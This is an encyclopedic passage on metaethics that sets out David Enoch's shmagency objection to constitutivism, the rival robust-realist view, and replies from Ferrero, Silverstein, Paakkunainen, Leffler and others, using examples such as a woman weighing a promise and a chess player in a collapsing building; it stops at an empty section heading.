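# The shmagency objection and the dispute between constitutivism and robust realism

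## Two accounts of where reasons come from

Constitutivism and robust realism are rival theories of reasons for action. They belong to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral and other norms are and why they bind anyone. Robust realists hold that there are facts about what people have reason to do, and that these facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes or on what it is to be an agent. Constitutivists hold that reasons come from agency itself, from the features a being must have to act at all. Since 2006 much of the dispute has been about an argument by David Enoch, a robust realist. He argues that constitutivists first need a reason to be an agent rather than a "shmagent", his word for a being very like an agent that lacks those features.

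### The normative question

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but when the day comes she would much rather stay in bed. She remembers the promise and accepts that, by the ordinary rules of promising, she has an obligation to go. She can even explain where those rules come from. Her parents taught her to keep her word, and people could hardly live together if nobody did. But she still asks why she really must go.

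In her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, which she expanded into a book in 1996, Christine Korsgaard called this demand the normative question. The question is what justifies the claims that morality, or any other norm, makes on the person who has to live up to them. It comes up in the first person, when someone must decide what to do, and explaining how the practice arose does not settle it. Korsgaard's example is the view, attributed to the eighteenth-century satirist Bernard Mandeville by his critics, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. She argues that this might be a reasonable account of how moral rules came about, but that anyone who believed it would lose their commitment to the rules.

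Two other questions sound similar to the normative question. A person may wonder whether the norm applies to her case (did "I'll try to come" amount to a promise?), or whether she can find the motivation to comply. Answering either one doesn't answer the normative question. Korsgaard's hardest case is someone whom morality requires to face death rather than do a certain thing. This person may have no doubt about what morality requires and still need to know whether such a terrible claim is justified.

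The woman in bed wants a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of going. Her dislike of carrying boxes might explain why she stays at home, but it need not justify staying. A norm has authority when it gives people normative reasons, and many norms have none. A club's forgotten by-law against whistling is still a rule, but perhaps nobody has any reason to obey it.

Authority is hard to explain because the obvious explanations either leave it out or assume it. Thomas Hobbes traced obligation to a sovereign with the power to punish. Korsgaard points out that if the sovereign's authority is only this power, then a criminal who escapes punishment had no obligation and committed no crime. One might instead appeal to a further norm and say that people must obey the sovereign because they agreed to. Samuel Clarke, an early defender of realism, objected to Hobbes that this leaves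 unexplained what obliges people to keep agreements. Similarly, if someone tells the woman that she owes her friend a favour from last year, she can ask why she must return favours. If her question has an answer, the questions must stop somewhere, and robust realists and constitutivists disagree about where.

### Robust realism

For the robust realist, it stops at a fact. Enoch (2007), in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, describes the view as the claim that there are non-natural, irreducibly normative truths, which people discover rather than create or construct when their normative inquiries succeed. "Irreducibly normative" means that what it is for there to be a reason cannot be captured in other terms, such as what people want or what their society approves of. "Non-natural" means that these truths are not of the kind that the sciences study. Enoch's examples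 in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) include that people should care about their own future well-being and that they should not humiliate others. On this view, it is simply true that the woman's promise counts in favour of going, and it would still be true if she stopped thinking so.

Enoch's realism is primarily about reasons in general and secondarily about morality, so it competes directly with constitutivism. In an interview with Marshall, *Shameless realism goes robust*, he called it "shameless" because he accepts the metaphysical commitments that some other realists try to avoid. He still thinks normative facts are tied to ordinary ones, and he cannot make sense of two actions that share all their non-moral features when only one is wrong. He is drawn to the view partly by how people ought to handle disagreement. If two friends can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them,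 and one prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, they should compromise, perhaps on strawberry. If they disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, one of them may well have the right to stand firm. Enoch takes this difference to be close to what many people mean when they call a matter objective.

### Constitutivism

The constitutivist looks instead to what the woman is and what she is doing. Enoch's *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) describes constitutivism as a family of views whose defenders hope to ground normativity in norms, standards, motives or aims that are constitutive of action and agency. On these views, authoritative norms hold because of more basic facts about the features something must have to be an agent or an action.

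Ordinary things have constitutive standards, and a thing that meets the standards of its kind well is good as a member of that kind. *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Korsgaard's example of a house. The function of a house is to be a habitable shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is to that extent a bad one, and a pile of bricks that could shelter nobody is not a house. The standard applies because of what kind of thing a house is, whether or not anyone wants a dry one. Price is not a constitutive standard, since a thing can be a house at any price. Chess also has constitutive standards, which are the rules for moving the pieces together with the aim of checkmate. A move that breaks the rules is not a chess move, and a legal move is better, as a chess move, the nearer it brings the player to checkmate.

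Constitutivists think that action has standards of this sort, and the clearest candidate is the rule that one should take the means to one's ends. Korsgaard, following Kant, derives this rule from the nature of willing. She argues that to will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and that to do this is to set oneself to use the available means. On this account, a person who takes no interest in the means is only wishing for the end. The rule describes how a will must operate in order to be a will, and the derivation does not refer to any prior fact that people ought to take the means to their ends.

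The example also shows why the project attracts people. Korsgaard observes that very few people have ever supposed that the force of means-end reasoning requires adding special normative entities to the scientific picture of the world. Many critics have found such entities suspect. J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else, and that people would need a special faculty to perceive them. If every norm with authority came from agency, as the rule about means seems to, people could have binding norms without any independent normative facts, and philosophers would not have to explain how anyone knows such facts. Enoch himself, in *Constitutivism*, a chapter on the work of Michael Smith, calls the thought natural and attractive on these grounds.

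Norms also face a regress. As Silverstein (2015) puts it in *The Shmagency Question*, one can ask of any norm what reason there is to follow it, and it seems that only a further norm could provide one. A norm that came from the nature of action would need no such support. Asking whether one should follow it would make no sense, because action is, in part, behaviour that falls under its authority.

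Constitutivism holds that certain considerations are reasons because of what agency is. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that agents are by nature beings that respond to reasons, while the reasons exist independently of them. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, calls this weaker claim a tracking view and cites Joseph Raz as a prominent defender. If the tracking view is right, a careful study of agency may reveal which reasons there are, much as a thermometer reveals how warm a room is, but agency does not make them reasons.

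So a robust realist can accept the tracking view but must reject constitutivism. Enoch told Marshall that a fully rational person might respond negatively to every wrong action, but that saying wrongness consists in that response is a very different claim. In Korsgaard's version of the contrast, the realist thinks a procedure for answering practical questions is correct because it leads to truths that exist independently of it, whereas she thinks there are truths about what to do because there are correct procedures for answering those questions.

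### Four accounts of agency

Constitutivists disagree about what agency is, and therefore about which norms come from it. For Korsgaard, to act is to make oneself into an agent, a view she states most fully in *Self-Constitution* (2009). An agent must be effective, which requires following Kant's hypothetical imperative, the rule about means and ends. An agent must also be autonomous, or self-governing, which requires following his categorical imperative, the rule that one act only on principles that could serve as laws for everyone. Garnett's review of the book sums up her position as the claim that anyone who is trying to act is thereby trying to conform to these principles, though Korsgaard allows that people may do so badly.

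J. David Velleman holds that agents are distinguished by a drive for self-understanding. Whatever else they want, people who act want to understand what they are doing, and this desire influences which of their other desires they pursue and how they fit them together. On his view, one action is better than another, as an action, if it makes more sense to the person who performs it. The resulting norm is to pursue self-understanding, and following it need not lead to a recognisably moral life.

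Smith holds that the function of an agent is to realise its desires. A good agent therefore reliably forms true beliefs about the means to what it wants, and is instrumentally rational in single cases and across its desires as a whole. Smith adds that an agent in the best working order has further desires that make for coherence and dispose it towards broadly moral conduct. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) seeks what he calls the "holy grail of moral philosophy", an argument that anyone who had and used the ability to respond rationally to their situation would choose the moral course.

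James Dreier requires much less of an agent. In his account, an agent is disposed to deliberate by an instrumental rule: take what you acknowledge to be the means to the ends you desire. The rule doesn't limit what an agent may desire, and no moral norm follows from it.

These differences affect what the woman with the promise has reason to do. Korsgaard and Smith hope to show that morality already binds her because she is an agent. Velleman would direct her to whichever course she can make better sense of, which is probably getting up if she thinks of herself as a loyal friend. Under Dreier's rule, she has a reason to go if going serves some desire of hers, but none if all she wants is to sleep.

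### From a good exercise of agency to a reason

Even a constitutivist who has the right account of agency needs one more step. What the standards of agency yield, to begin with, is a verdict of the same form as a verdict on a house or a chess move. Paakkunainen writes it roughly like this, with *p* standing for some consideration, such as the woman's having given her word:

> A's doing X for the reason that *p* is good as an exercise of agency.

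The constitutivist wants to arrive at something else:

> The fact that *p* is a normative reason for A to do X.

The first sentence is about how good an action is as an example of its kind. The woman asked what really counts in favour of doing it, which is what the second sentence is about.

A move can be correct in chess without being what the player should do. Silverstein imagines a player for whom advancing the rook is the correct move, in a building that is about to collapse. The danger doesn't make it a worse chess move, but the player should get out. Even without an emergency, a fine bishop move may not matter to someone who has no interest in the game and a better use for the pieces as firewood.

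A constitutivist therefore has to explain why the standards of agency give reasons to those who fall under them, when the standards of chess alone do not. Paakkunainen notes that a chess set makes no moves, whereas agents themselves exercise their agency and meet or miss its standards in doing so. This difference does not by itself explain how the standards of agency could give anyone a reason, and Enoch aims his objection at this step.

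## Enoch's argument, premise by premise

Enoch first made the objection in his 2006 paper *Agency, Shmagency: Why Normativity Won't Come from What Is Constitutive of Action*. Silverstein reports that Enoch addressed it to Korsgaard and Velleman, though he meant it to apply to all constitutivists. Ferrero (2009) notes in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that Elijah Millgram had raised a similar worry a year before Enoch, without rejecting the whole approach.

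The argument has six steps. An "enterprise" here is any game, practice or institution that has constitutive standards.

1. The fact that a standard is constitutive of an enterprise does not by itself give anyone a normative reason to meet it.
2. Such a standard gives a person reasons only if that person has a reason to engage in the enterprise.
3. Agency is no exception.
4. So the standards of agency give a person reasons only if that person has a reason to be an agent.
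5. The standards of agency cannot supply a reason to be an agent.
6. So constitutivism is not the whole account of normativity.

Enoch's argument works whether or not anyone has a reason to be an agent. If nobody has one, the standards of agency give nobody any reasons. If people do have one, it comes from somewhere other than those standards, and the constitutivists' account leaves out the reason that all the others depend on.

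### The chess analogy

The first two steps rest on examples from games. In one, as Silverstein retells it, a chess player in a collapsing building should leave, even though advancing her rook is the best move. The example is meant to show that the correct chess move has no significance for a player unless she has some reason to play chess.

The example alone does not establish that. Someone could reply that the player does have a reason to advance the rook, but that it is much weaker than her reason to save her life.

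The player who cannot stop is a better case for Enoch. He holds that the rules of a game would give her no reasons even if she were already playing and could not quit. Paakkunainen illustrates this with an invented game in which the players steal food from children. The game has constitutive standards, so some thefts are better moves than others, and one player finds that she can't stop playing. Snatching a sandwich from a distracted six-year-old may be an excellent move, but it is hard to believe that she has even a slight reason to do it, let alone one that a stronger reason defeats. The case also suggests that someone can be stuck in an enterprise without having reason to do well at it. This matters because many constitutivists will say that people can quit chess but not agency.

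One way to resist the first premise is to say that merely having an aim gives a person some reason to pursue it. Paul Katsafanas defends a constitutivism of this sort. If he is right, the premise is false of any enterprise that involves having an aim, and the food thief does have a reason, however weak, to take the sandwich. As Paakkunainen points out, this reply makes constitutivism part of a more general theory on which all kinds of aims give people reasons. Most constitutivists hope for more than that, because many reasons would then have nothing to do with the aim of agency in particular.

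The second premise goes further. If the rules of chess do not give anyone reasons by themselves, something has to be added, and the obvious candidate is a reason to play. Once a player has such a reason, perhaps because she enjoys chess or has promised her nephew a match, it matters to her whether a bishop move is a good one. Ferrero adds that the rules cannot provide this reason. A player who begins to suspect that she is wasting her afternoon can keep playing while she thinks it over, but working out whether she should be playing is not part of the game.

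It doesn't follow that every enterprise needs a reason to engage in it. Paakkunainen considers a suggestion she credits to David Horst, that games show only that *something* must be added to constitutive standards before they yield reasons. For agency, that addition might be something other than a reason to be an agent. The examples therefore support the first premise better than the second.

### From chess to agency

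Constitutivists can accept everything so far about games. They claim only that the standards of agency give people reasons, not that constitutive standards as such do. So much depends on the third premise, that agency is no exception. Enoch wrote in 2006 that constitutivists must show that "the 'game' of agency is one we have reason to play" (quoted in Silverstein).

Enoch supports this premise with an analogy to games, but the analogy cannot prove that agency works in the same way. Paakkunainen reads Enoch as in effect conceding this in his 2011 paper, *Shmagency Revisited*. The premise is best understood as a presumption. Other constitutive standards seem to need outside support, so anyone who thinks the standards of agency do not need it should explain what makes them different. Ferrero accepts the challenge and argues that agency is inescapable in a way that no game is.

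The fifth premise, that the standards of agency cannot supply a reason to be an agent, may look too quick. Perhaps those standards favour remaining an agent. Velleman thinks that they do, because having and pursuing the aim of self-understanding itself helps people to understand themselves. But if the first three premises are true, this result has authority only over people who already have a reason to be agents. What Velleman would have established is this:

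> Anyone who has a reason to be an agent has a reason to be an agent.

That is true of everyone, and it gives nobody a reason to be anything. Similarly, a rule of chess that required players to keep playing would not give anyone a reason to take up chess. Velleman can still reject the earlier premises, and if one of them is false, his self-supporting aim may be harmless or even an advantage. But if he accepts those premises, he cannot use the aim to supply the missing reason.

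### What Enoch grants

Ferrero mentions two other objections to constitutivism. Some critics doubt that anything as general as agency could yield norms with much content. Others worry that if a person must meet the standards of agency to act at all, nobody could ever act badly. Enoch's argument depends on neither objection. He is willing to suppose that constitutivist accounts of agency are "immune to criticism" (quoted in Silverstein), and he also grants that constitutivists can derive norms from them. Silverstein thinks these concessions make the shmagency objection so potent, because improving an account of agency does nothing to answer it.

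Suppose Korsgaard is right that agency requires following the categorical imperative, and that the woman who promised to help her friend would violate it by staying in bed. According to Enoch, Korsgaard may conclude only that if the woman has a reason to be an agent, she has a reason to get up and carry boxes. Silverstein explains that such conclusions about what a person has reason to do depend on her having a reason to be an agent. Dreier's account of agency leads to a much less demanding conditional, that if the woman has a reason to be an agent, she has a reason to take the means to whatever she desires. Both conclusions are still conditional, so neither settles what she really has reason to do, which is what she wanted to know.

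The if-clause is about whether she has a reason, not what she wants. Paakkunainen distinguishes two things philosophers may mean when they call a norm's authority hypothetical. They may mean that the norm binds a person only given her inclinations, as advice about training binds only someone who would like to run a marathon, or that it binds her only given some further reason to comply. Enoch's conditional is of the second sort. Even if the woman were very fond of being an agent, this would not satisfy the if-clause unless her fondness gave her a reason.

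In his own summary of the argument, Enoch allows that the norms of agency can matter to people who have an independent reason to be agents, just as the rules of a game can matter to someone with an independent reason to play. He denies only that constitutivism can then be a complete account of what people should do. A philosopher who only wanted to know what agency requires of people who have reason to be agents could accept the argument and continue that project.

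### The shmagent

The shmagent does not appear in any of the six steps. When asked why the standards of agency matter, constitutivists are likely to reply that a being without the aim of agency would not be acting at all. Enoch introduces the shmagent to answer that reply.

Enoch describes the shmagent as "a nonagent who is very similar to agents" but who lacks the aim that is constitutive of agency. It performs "shmactions", events very like actions except that they lack the aim that actions must have. In a speech that Ferrero reproduces, it replies to Korsgaard: "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." It is happy to agree that perhaps it cannot count as an agent unless it aims at constituting itself, but it wants to know why it should be an agent.

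The woman in bed could say much the same. Suppose a follower of Korsgaard tells her that if she gave up on principles altogether, her staying in bed would not be an action. She may reply that she will call it a shmaction and stay in bed anyway. The constitutivist has told her which word applies to what she is doing, and this threatens her only if she has some reason to want the word "action" to apply instead. The example helps show why the first premise might hold for agency as well as for chess, but adds no further evidence that it does.

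The objection is general because a shmagent lacks whatever a given theory treats as constitutive of agency, so each theory has a different one. Velleman's shmagent would have no drive to understand what it was doing, and Dreier's would have no disposition to reason from ends to means. Some shmagents are easier to imagine than others. Someone could plausibly plan her life and keep her appointments without any commitment to the categorical imperative. A being with no tendency to take the means to its ends is much stranger, and it is less clear how closely it could resemble an agent.

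Ferrero, who defends constitutivism, shows that Enoch's move can be repeated indefinitely. Suppose constitutivists retreat to "uberagency", Ferrero's name for a wider enterprise that includes both agency and shmagency, and try to find authoritative norms in its constitutive standards. Enoch could then describe a shm-uberagent, who is indifferent to those standards, and ask what reason there is to be an uberagent. If the move works once, it works at every level, and no unconditional obligation could ever come from constitutive standards. Ferrero concludes that constitutivists have to stop the move at the first step, by showing that agency is not like a game.

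The figure of the shmagent has a drawback for Enoch. A being that demands reasons and argues about them looks very much like an agent, so readers may wonder whether a shmagent could ask its question at all. Enoch later played down the importance of who asks it. His premises are about what gives people reasons, and they do not require anyone to argue from outside agency.

### Whether the premises mention realism

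The premises refer to standards, enterprises and normative reasons, and constitutivists believe in all of these. None of the premises states the claims that distinguish robust realism, which are that reasons are irreducibly normative and that they hold independently of everyone's attitudes. The second premise requires a reason to engage in an enterprise but doesn't restrict where that reason comes from. Someone who thinks that all reasons depend on desires could accept it for chess. On this view, a person has a reason to play chess if playing would satisfy one of her desires, and her good moves matter because she has that reason.

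The conclusion is neutral in the same way. If the argument is sound, either the standards of agency give no reasons or some reason has another source. A robust realist will say the source is an irreducible normative fact, while a desire theorist will say it is a desire. Enoch would need a separate argument to get from the failure of constitutivism to the truth of realism.

Enoch expresses a more distinctively realist doubt in *Taking Morality Seriously*, where he suggests that normative facts are "just too different" from other facts to be reduced to them. Anyone who shared this doubt would reject constitutivism at once, because constitutivists hope to explain reasons by facts about agency that are not themselves facts about reasons. But, as Paakkunainen notes, Enoch does not present the shmagency objection as a version of this doubt. If the doubt were the real objection, he could state it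 directly, and it would be unclear why anyone should ask about a reason to be an agent. The premises alone do not settle the harder question of whether the second premise convinces only people who already think of reasons as realists do.

### Normatively non-arbitrary status

In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch restates the objection with less emphasis on the shmagent. Paakkunainen quotes him as denying that a standard gains "normatively non-arbitrary status" merely by being constitutive of some enterprise. A thing can belong to many kinds, and most kinds have standards. The woman in bed is an agent, but she may also be a chess player and a tenant, and we could invent many more enterprises in which she is already doing well or badly. Constitutivists claim that one of these sets of standards gives her reasons. Enoch asks what is special about that set, and he doesn't accept "it is constitutive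 of agency" as an answer, because every other set is constitutive of something too.

Enoch also compares the norms of agency with desires. Even if such norms exist, he argues, they may be just as arbitrary as other features that people find in themselves. A man may discover that he wants to count the blades of grass on his lawn, but most people would doubt that merely wanting this gives him a reason to do it. If he discovered that an aim of self-understanding was built into everything he did, he would have learned something deeper about himself, but he could still ask whether that aim gave him any reasons. The comparison will not persuade philosophers who think that desires do give people reasons.

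Constitutivists might find this version easier to meet. In 2006 Enoch demanded a reason to be an agent. The demand for non-arbitrary status seems to allow other ways of explaining why agency's standards give reasons when those of chess do not. Enoch still expects the explanation to involve an independent reason to be an agent. If it does, he argues, constitutivists must give up their ambition to provide what he calls "the whole, or the most foundational, account of normativity".

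### Leffler's version

Other philosophers have stated the objection quite differently. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, gives it two premises, which come to this:

- P1. If constitutivism is true, people cannot escape the conditions of agency that explain their reasons.
- P2. People can escape those conditions.
- C. So constitutivism is false.

The argument concerns what Leffler calls normatively forceful reasons, which a person cannot legitimately ignore just because she wants something else. Escaping the conditions means in fact lacking them, whether or not one would be right to. Enoch supports P2 with the shmagent, a being that has nearly everything an agent has but lacks the features that explain the norms.

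This argument differs from Enoch's, though Leffler offers it as a formal statement of Enoch's objection and, in a note, calls it the standard interpretation. Enoch's six steps include no claim that anyone can escape agency. In a 2011 passage that Leffler quotes, Enoch concedes that agency is "naturally inescapable for us" but insists that this makes no difference. He thinks that inferring "you should do this" from "you inescapably do this" is no better than inferring it from "you actually do this". The player who cannot stop illustrates the same point. Leffler's version is about whether people can escape agency, and he treats the idea that they might need a reason to be agents as a secondary extension.

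The two arguments are also about different people. Enoch's applies to the woman in bed, who is an agent and may be unable to stop being one while she makes up her mind. He asks whether the standards that apply to her give her any reasons. Leffler's version is more worrying in the case of a neighbour who talks, plans and makes promises but has never had the feature from which the constitutivist derives the duty to keep them. If that feature explains the duty, the constitutivist seems unable to say that the neighbour has a duty to keep his promises. In *Rationality, Shmationality*, Leffler (2024) calls this problem "modal escapability". It arises if there could be a sophisticated being that lacked the feature from the start, even if no actual agent could shed it.

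A constitutivist could answer Leffler by rejecting P1 and accepting that reasons for action apply only to agents. Leffler finds a similar restriction tolerable for reasons for belief, since it is not obviously implausible that a being with no beliefs has no such reasons. This reply would not satisfy Enoch, because his question is about agents. A proof that agency is inescapable would refute P2, but it would not satisfy Enoch either unless it also explained why people have reason to do well at something they cannot stop doing.

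## Whether the question must be askable from outside agency

Many constitutivists have replied to Enoch by asking who could pose his question. "Why be an agent?" is an internal question when an agent asks it, as someone might when wondering whether to go on living, and an external one when asked from a standpoint outside agency, such as the shmagent's. If nobody can occupy such a standpoint, constitutivists may have no external question to answer.

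### Asking for reasons as a form of action

Ferrero argues that the external question cannot arise, partly because agency, unlike chess, has the largest "jurisdiction" of any enterprise. Anyone who plays chess or runs for office is also exercising agency. Even someone who suspended all her projects to reconsider them together would still be exercising agency.

The other difference is what Ferrero calls closure. A chess player can leave the game to ask whether chess is worth her time, but she cannot leave agency in the same way to ask whether agency is, because seeking and weighing practical reasons is itself an exercise of agency.

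A shmagent that really wants a reason to be an agent is already taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, and so it is an agent. If it is indifferent to reasons, the sounds it makes are not a request for one, and nobody owes it an answer. Ferrero compares such a creature to a parrot taught to recite a "shmagency mantra".

On Ferrero's view, people can stop being agents, but they follow the standards of agency until they do. A person considering suicide, for example, may be about to leave agency for good. While she considers it, she is still trying to find out whether she has good enough reason to die, and if she decides to go ahead, she must still take the means to her end.

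Enoch suggested in 2006 that a shmagent who could not opt out of agency might still play the game half-heartedly and under protest. This is possible in chess, where someone forced to play at gunpoint could make excellent moves without caring about checkmate, because his aim is to stay alive. Ferrero replies that he is only pretending to play, and that pretending is something people do intentionally, so a person who pretended to be an agent would be one.

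### Falling asleep and waking up

Silverstein also thinks that the external question fails, but he wants constitutivists to stop calling agency inescapable. People stop being agents whenever they fall asleep, and taking a pill or being hit by a bus can have the same effect. Korsgaard and Katsafanas point out that any attempt to avoid acting is itself an action. Silverstein answers that he can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but this doesn't make the office inescapable, and he can still sensibly ask whether to stay there.

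Silverstein therefore treats the internal question as an ordinary practical one. People ask versions of it when they wonder whether to take a nap or have a third martini, and a soldier may have to ask whether to throw himself on a grenade. He rejects Enoch's suggestion that a norm of agency would undermine itself if it ever required people to stop being agents. Suppose that agency aimed at pleasure, so that the correct action was always the one that brought the agent the most pleasure. People often enjoy themselves more when they are not trying to, so this norm might sometimes require them to stop deliberating altogether. The requirement would still have authority for them, because they were agents when they became subject to it. The norm would stop applying while they were not agents and apply again as soon as they were.

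The external question is different because it concerns reasons for a being that cannot choose. Silverstein holds that only beings capable of acting for reasons can have reasons to act. A sleeping woman cannot wake up for a reason, so it would be absurd to insist that she has a reason to wake up. Likewise, a shmagent cannot have a reason to choose agency.

Enoch might reply that shmagents have reasons for "shmaction" instead. Silverstein says one could just as well announce that rocks perform "ractions", and this would not show that rocks have reasons for anything. Silverstein also doubts that a shmagent would be much like an agent. According to Korsgaard and Velleman, the feature the shmagent lacks is what enables agents to act for reasons. Without it, the shmagent might be more like a squirrel, which does many things but, on their accounts, none for a reason. Enoch has granted these accounts,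 so he cannot assume that a being could lack the feature and still act for reasons.

Silverstein's argument depends on the principle that only a being able to act on reasons can have them. Enoch seems at times to reject this principle. He points out that "Why should I be an agent rather than a shmagent?" makes sense on its face, even without mentioning the speaker's aims. Silverstein replies that the question seems clear only because it is ambiguous. If it is about what an agent should do, it is the internal question, which he thinks the norms of agency can answer. If it is about what a non-agent should do, he cannot make sense of it.

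### The paper-sceptic and the reluctant patriot

In 2011 Enoch replied that it does not matter whether the shmagent can speak. He imagines a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers, as opposed to books, corrupts the intellect. She is inconsistent, but philosophers who write papers cannot ignore her argument for that reason, because if it is sound, they should stop writing papers. Enoch sees the sceptic about agency the same way, as "the embodiment of a problem we face" (quoted in Leffler).

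The woman in bed is already an agent. If she needs a reason to be an agent before the standards of agency can give her any reasons, learning that no shmagent could ask for such a reason would not help her.

Enoch's other example is his own reluctant patriotism. He thinks patriotism is morally unjustified and would argue against it, yet the flag and the national anthem move him, and he cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He has tried to stop caring and failed. The reply "But you do care!" is true, but it does not settle whether he should care.

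The patriot's case shows that someone who cannot get rid of an attitude may still judge it unjustified. It is aimed at constitutivists who think that the question of whether to be an agent is moot because people have no alternative. Their thought has some force, since, as Silverstein observes, a man falling from a great height has little use for the question of whether he should be falling. But Ferrero came to agree that psychological compulsion could not help constitutivism. If people were merely compelled to have the aims of agency, as an unwilling addict is compelled by a craving, it would be hard to see why those aims should give anyone reasons.

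Closure differs from this kind of compulsion, however. Enoch can criticise his patriotism because he has moral convictions that do not depend on it. Ferrero thinks nobody could criticise agency from a similarly independent standpoint. Even a person who disowned all her motives would be exercising her capacity to disown them, which is part of agency.

In 2018 Ferrero answered the paper-sceptic too. He admitted treating the shmagent as a real character, but said he had done so only to block the external question, which needs someone outside agency to ask it, and had never meant to prove that people have reason to be agents. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, the paper-sceptic's challenge is internal, because she writes papers herself and has an argument that should worry other people who do. Ferrero thinks Enoch has offered no comparable argument against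 agency. An agent may still ask whether to remain one, but the only norms she can consult are those of agency. To turn her question into an objection, critics would have to find an actual inconsistency in those norms, and Ferrero thinks they have only raised the possibility of one.

Ferrero had already considered in 2009 whether it would be circular for agents to use the standards of agency to decide whether to be agents. He argues that it would not, because whether to adopt a standard is a separate question from what the standard is. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal whether or not anyone should play. Similarly, the standards of agency determine what counts as a good answer to a practical question, without guaranteeing that the answer will favour agency. But a negative answer would be paradoxical. A woman who discovered that she had reason not to be an agent at all ought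 to stop responding to reasons immediately, yet if she stopped because of her discovery, she would be responding to a reason. Ferrero suggests that it may not even make sense to ask agents to justify their present exercise of agency.

Ferrero's demand for an inconsistency misses part of Enoch's argument. Enoch's second premise, about needing a reason to engage in an enterprise, could be true even if the norms of agency were consistent. Paakkunainen takes Enoch to be concerned with the content of the challenge and the case for it, whoever raises it. She says the paper-sceptic's argument would be just as good if it appeared in a book or if a freak quantum event wrote it in the sand. This seems the better reading of Enoch, who never mentions the shmagent in his six steps. Closure does distinguish agency from chess, which weakens the analogy behind Enoch's third premise, but it does not explain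 why agency's standards should give anyone reasons.

### Shmagents who could still ask

Paakkunainen also doubts that only agents can ask for practical reasons. She imagines a shmagent that reasons about what is true but never about what to do, performs no actions and has no use for practical reasons. But it understands what agents and reasons are, is interested in philosophy and finds Enoch's argument convincing. It then wonders whether agents have any reason to be agents. This seems coherent, just as someone who will never play chess can coherently wonder whether chess players are wasting their time.

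Ferrero could reply that following an argument is itself something one does for reasons. This is plausible for human philosophers, who choose what to think about and when to stop, but less obvious for a being whose thoughts simply follow the evidence.

Silverstein can reply more easily, because he eventually distinguishes the two questions by whom they are about, and Paakkunainen's shmagent is asking about agents. Its question is therefore internal, even though the shmagent stands outside agency, and Silverstein would say that the norms of agency determine the answer. Paakkunainen objects that other considerations might count too, since having to use our agency to look for an answer does not show that agency's standards supply the correct one. She does not think this helps Enoch, because she argues on separate grounds that constitutivists can do without a reason to be an agent. Velleman tries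 to rule out the other considerations with an argument about what the question means.

Leffler describes shmagents of a more practical kind, who are intelligent and well informed, reflect on what they do, and can say why they did it. He argues against Korsgaard by imagining Martians, whose behaviour comes from ordinary combinations of beliefs and desires, and Saturnians, who have "besires", single mental states that both represent the world and move them to act. The categorical imperative plays no part in either group's psychology.

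Suppose a Martian is deciding whether to cross a desert. It notices that the journey would be painful and that there is water on the other side, gives each fact some weight, and sets off. These facts seem to count for or against going, they vary in strength, and together they support a conclusion about what to do. Leffler argues that the Martian therefore has reasons, or something that plays exactly the same role. It can also ask whether to become an agent in Korsgaard's sense. The answer would matter to it, since becoming one would give it new norms to follow.

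Unlike Paakkunainen's shmagent, the Martian asks on its own behalf, so the example directly challenges Silverstein's claim that shmagents cannot have reasons. It also avoids Ferrero's argument, because Leffler accepts that agents cannot question agency from outside, but the Martians were never agents. Leffler thinks that if the Martians are said to have only "shmeasons", these differ from reasons only in name. He concludes that constitutivism explains at most some reasons, and is therefore probably false even of human ones.

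This conclusion is too quick. Leffler stipulates that the Martians do everything beings with reasons seem to do, and Korsgaard would deny that they could do it all without the categorical imperative. If she is wrong about that, the Martians refute her account of agency, but another constitutivist could simply count them as agents. For example, a Martian that reliably takes the means to its ends would satisfy Dreier's account, and Dreier could explain its reasons as he explains everyone else's. The more a theory requires of agents, the easier it is to describe a being that doesn't meet the requirements but still seems to have reasons.

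### Thin and thick agency

In 2012, Evan Tiffany turned this problem into a dilemma. On a thin conception of agency, an agent needs little, perhaps only the ability to act for reasons. A thick conception adds further commitments, such as Korsgaard's categorical imperative. Tiffany accepts that nobody can question thin agency from outside, but he thinks it is too minimal to yield norms with much content. A thick conception might yield such norms, but then people can ask why they should be agents of that sort. He accuses constitutivists of equivocating, because they rely on thin agency to show that agency is inescapable and on thick agency to derive the norms.

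An agent in the thin sense can raise his version of the objection, so it does not require a being outside agency altogether. The woman in bed is plainly such an agent, because she wants to sleep, remembers her promise, and is wondering what to do. Ferrero's argument may show that she cannot ask for a reason without already being responsive to reasons, but it does not follow that she has committed herself to the categorical imperative.

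Tubert's *Constitutive Arguments* (2010) raises a similar problem with what she calls an agent*, a person who is like an agent except that she does not care about moral requirements. A constitutivist may say that such a person is not autonomous. But perhaps she is autonomous*, which is the same thing without the morality, and can ask what is wrong with that. Tubert thinks constitutivists should try to derive moral requirements from a feature so basic that nothing without it would even resemble agency. If they succeeded, there could be no agent* to ask the question.

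Leffler replies that Tiffany begs the question. Constitutivists such as Korsgaard believe that anyone who acts for reasons in the relevant sense is already committed to the categorical imperative, so it is not an optional addition to a thinner kind of agency. If they are right, the woman in bed cannot be an agent in only the thinner sense, and Leffler thinks Tiffany needs to argue that she can.

That complaint is fair if Tiffany simply assumes that thin agents exist. But Korsgaard cannot assume that there are none, and Ferrero's closure argument does not prove it. Ferrero deliberately argued from a general concept of agency that all constitutivists share, and took no side on whether agency consists in self-constitution or self-understanding. He suggested that a shmagent indifferent to self-constitution might only be proposing a different conception of agency, and allowed that the general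 concept might be too thin to support substantial norms. In 2018 he called Tiffany's objection very serious and admitted that he had no ready answer to it.

Silverstein and Paakkunainen both treat the problem as separate from Enoch's, but it is still a problem for anyone who hopes to derive morality from agency by showing that nobody can stand outside agency. Dreier's means-end rule might pass Tubert's test, but it has no moral content.

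## Whether the demand for a reason assumes realism

A constitutivist may suspect that Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent is unfair. Whether it is depends on what he means by such a reason. If it has to be the kind of fact that only robust realists believe in, constitutivists cannot supply one, but they never said they could. Enoch can instead ask for a reason without assuming realism, but his objection then proves much less than he hoped.

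### What it is to beg the question

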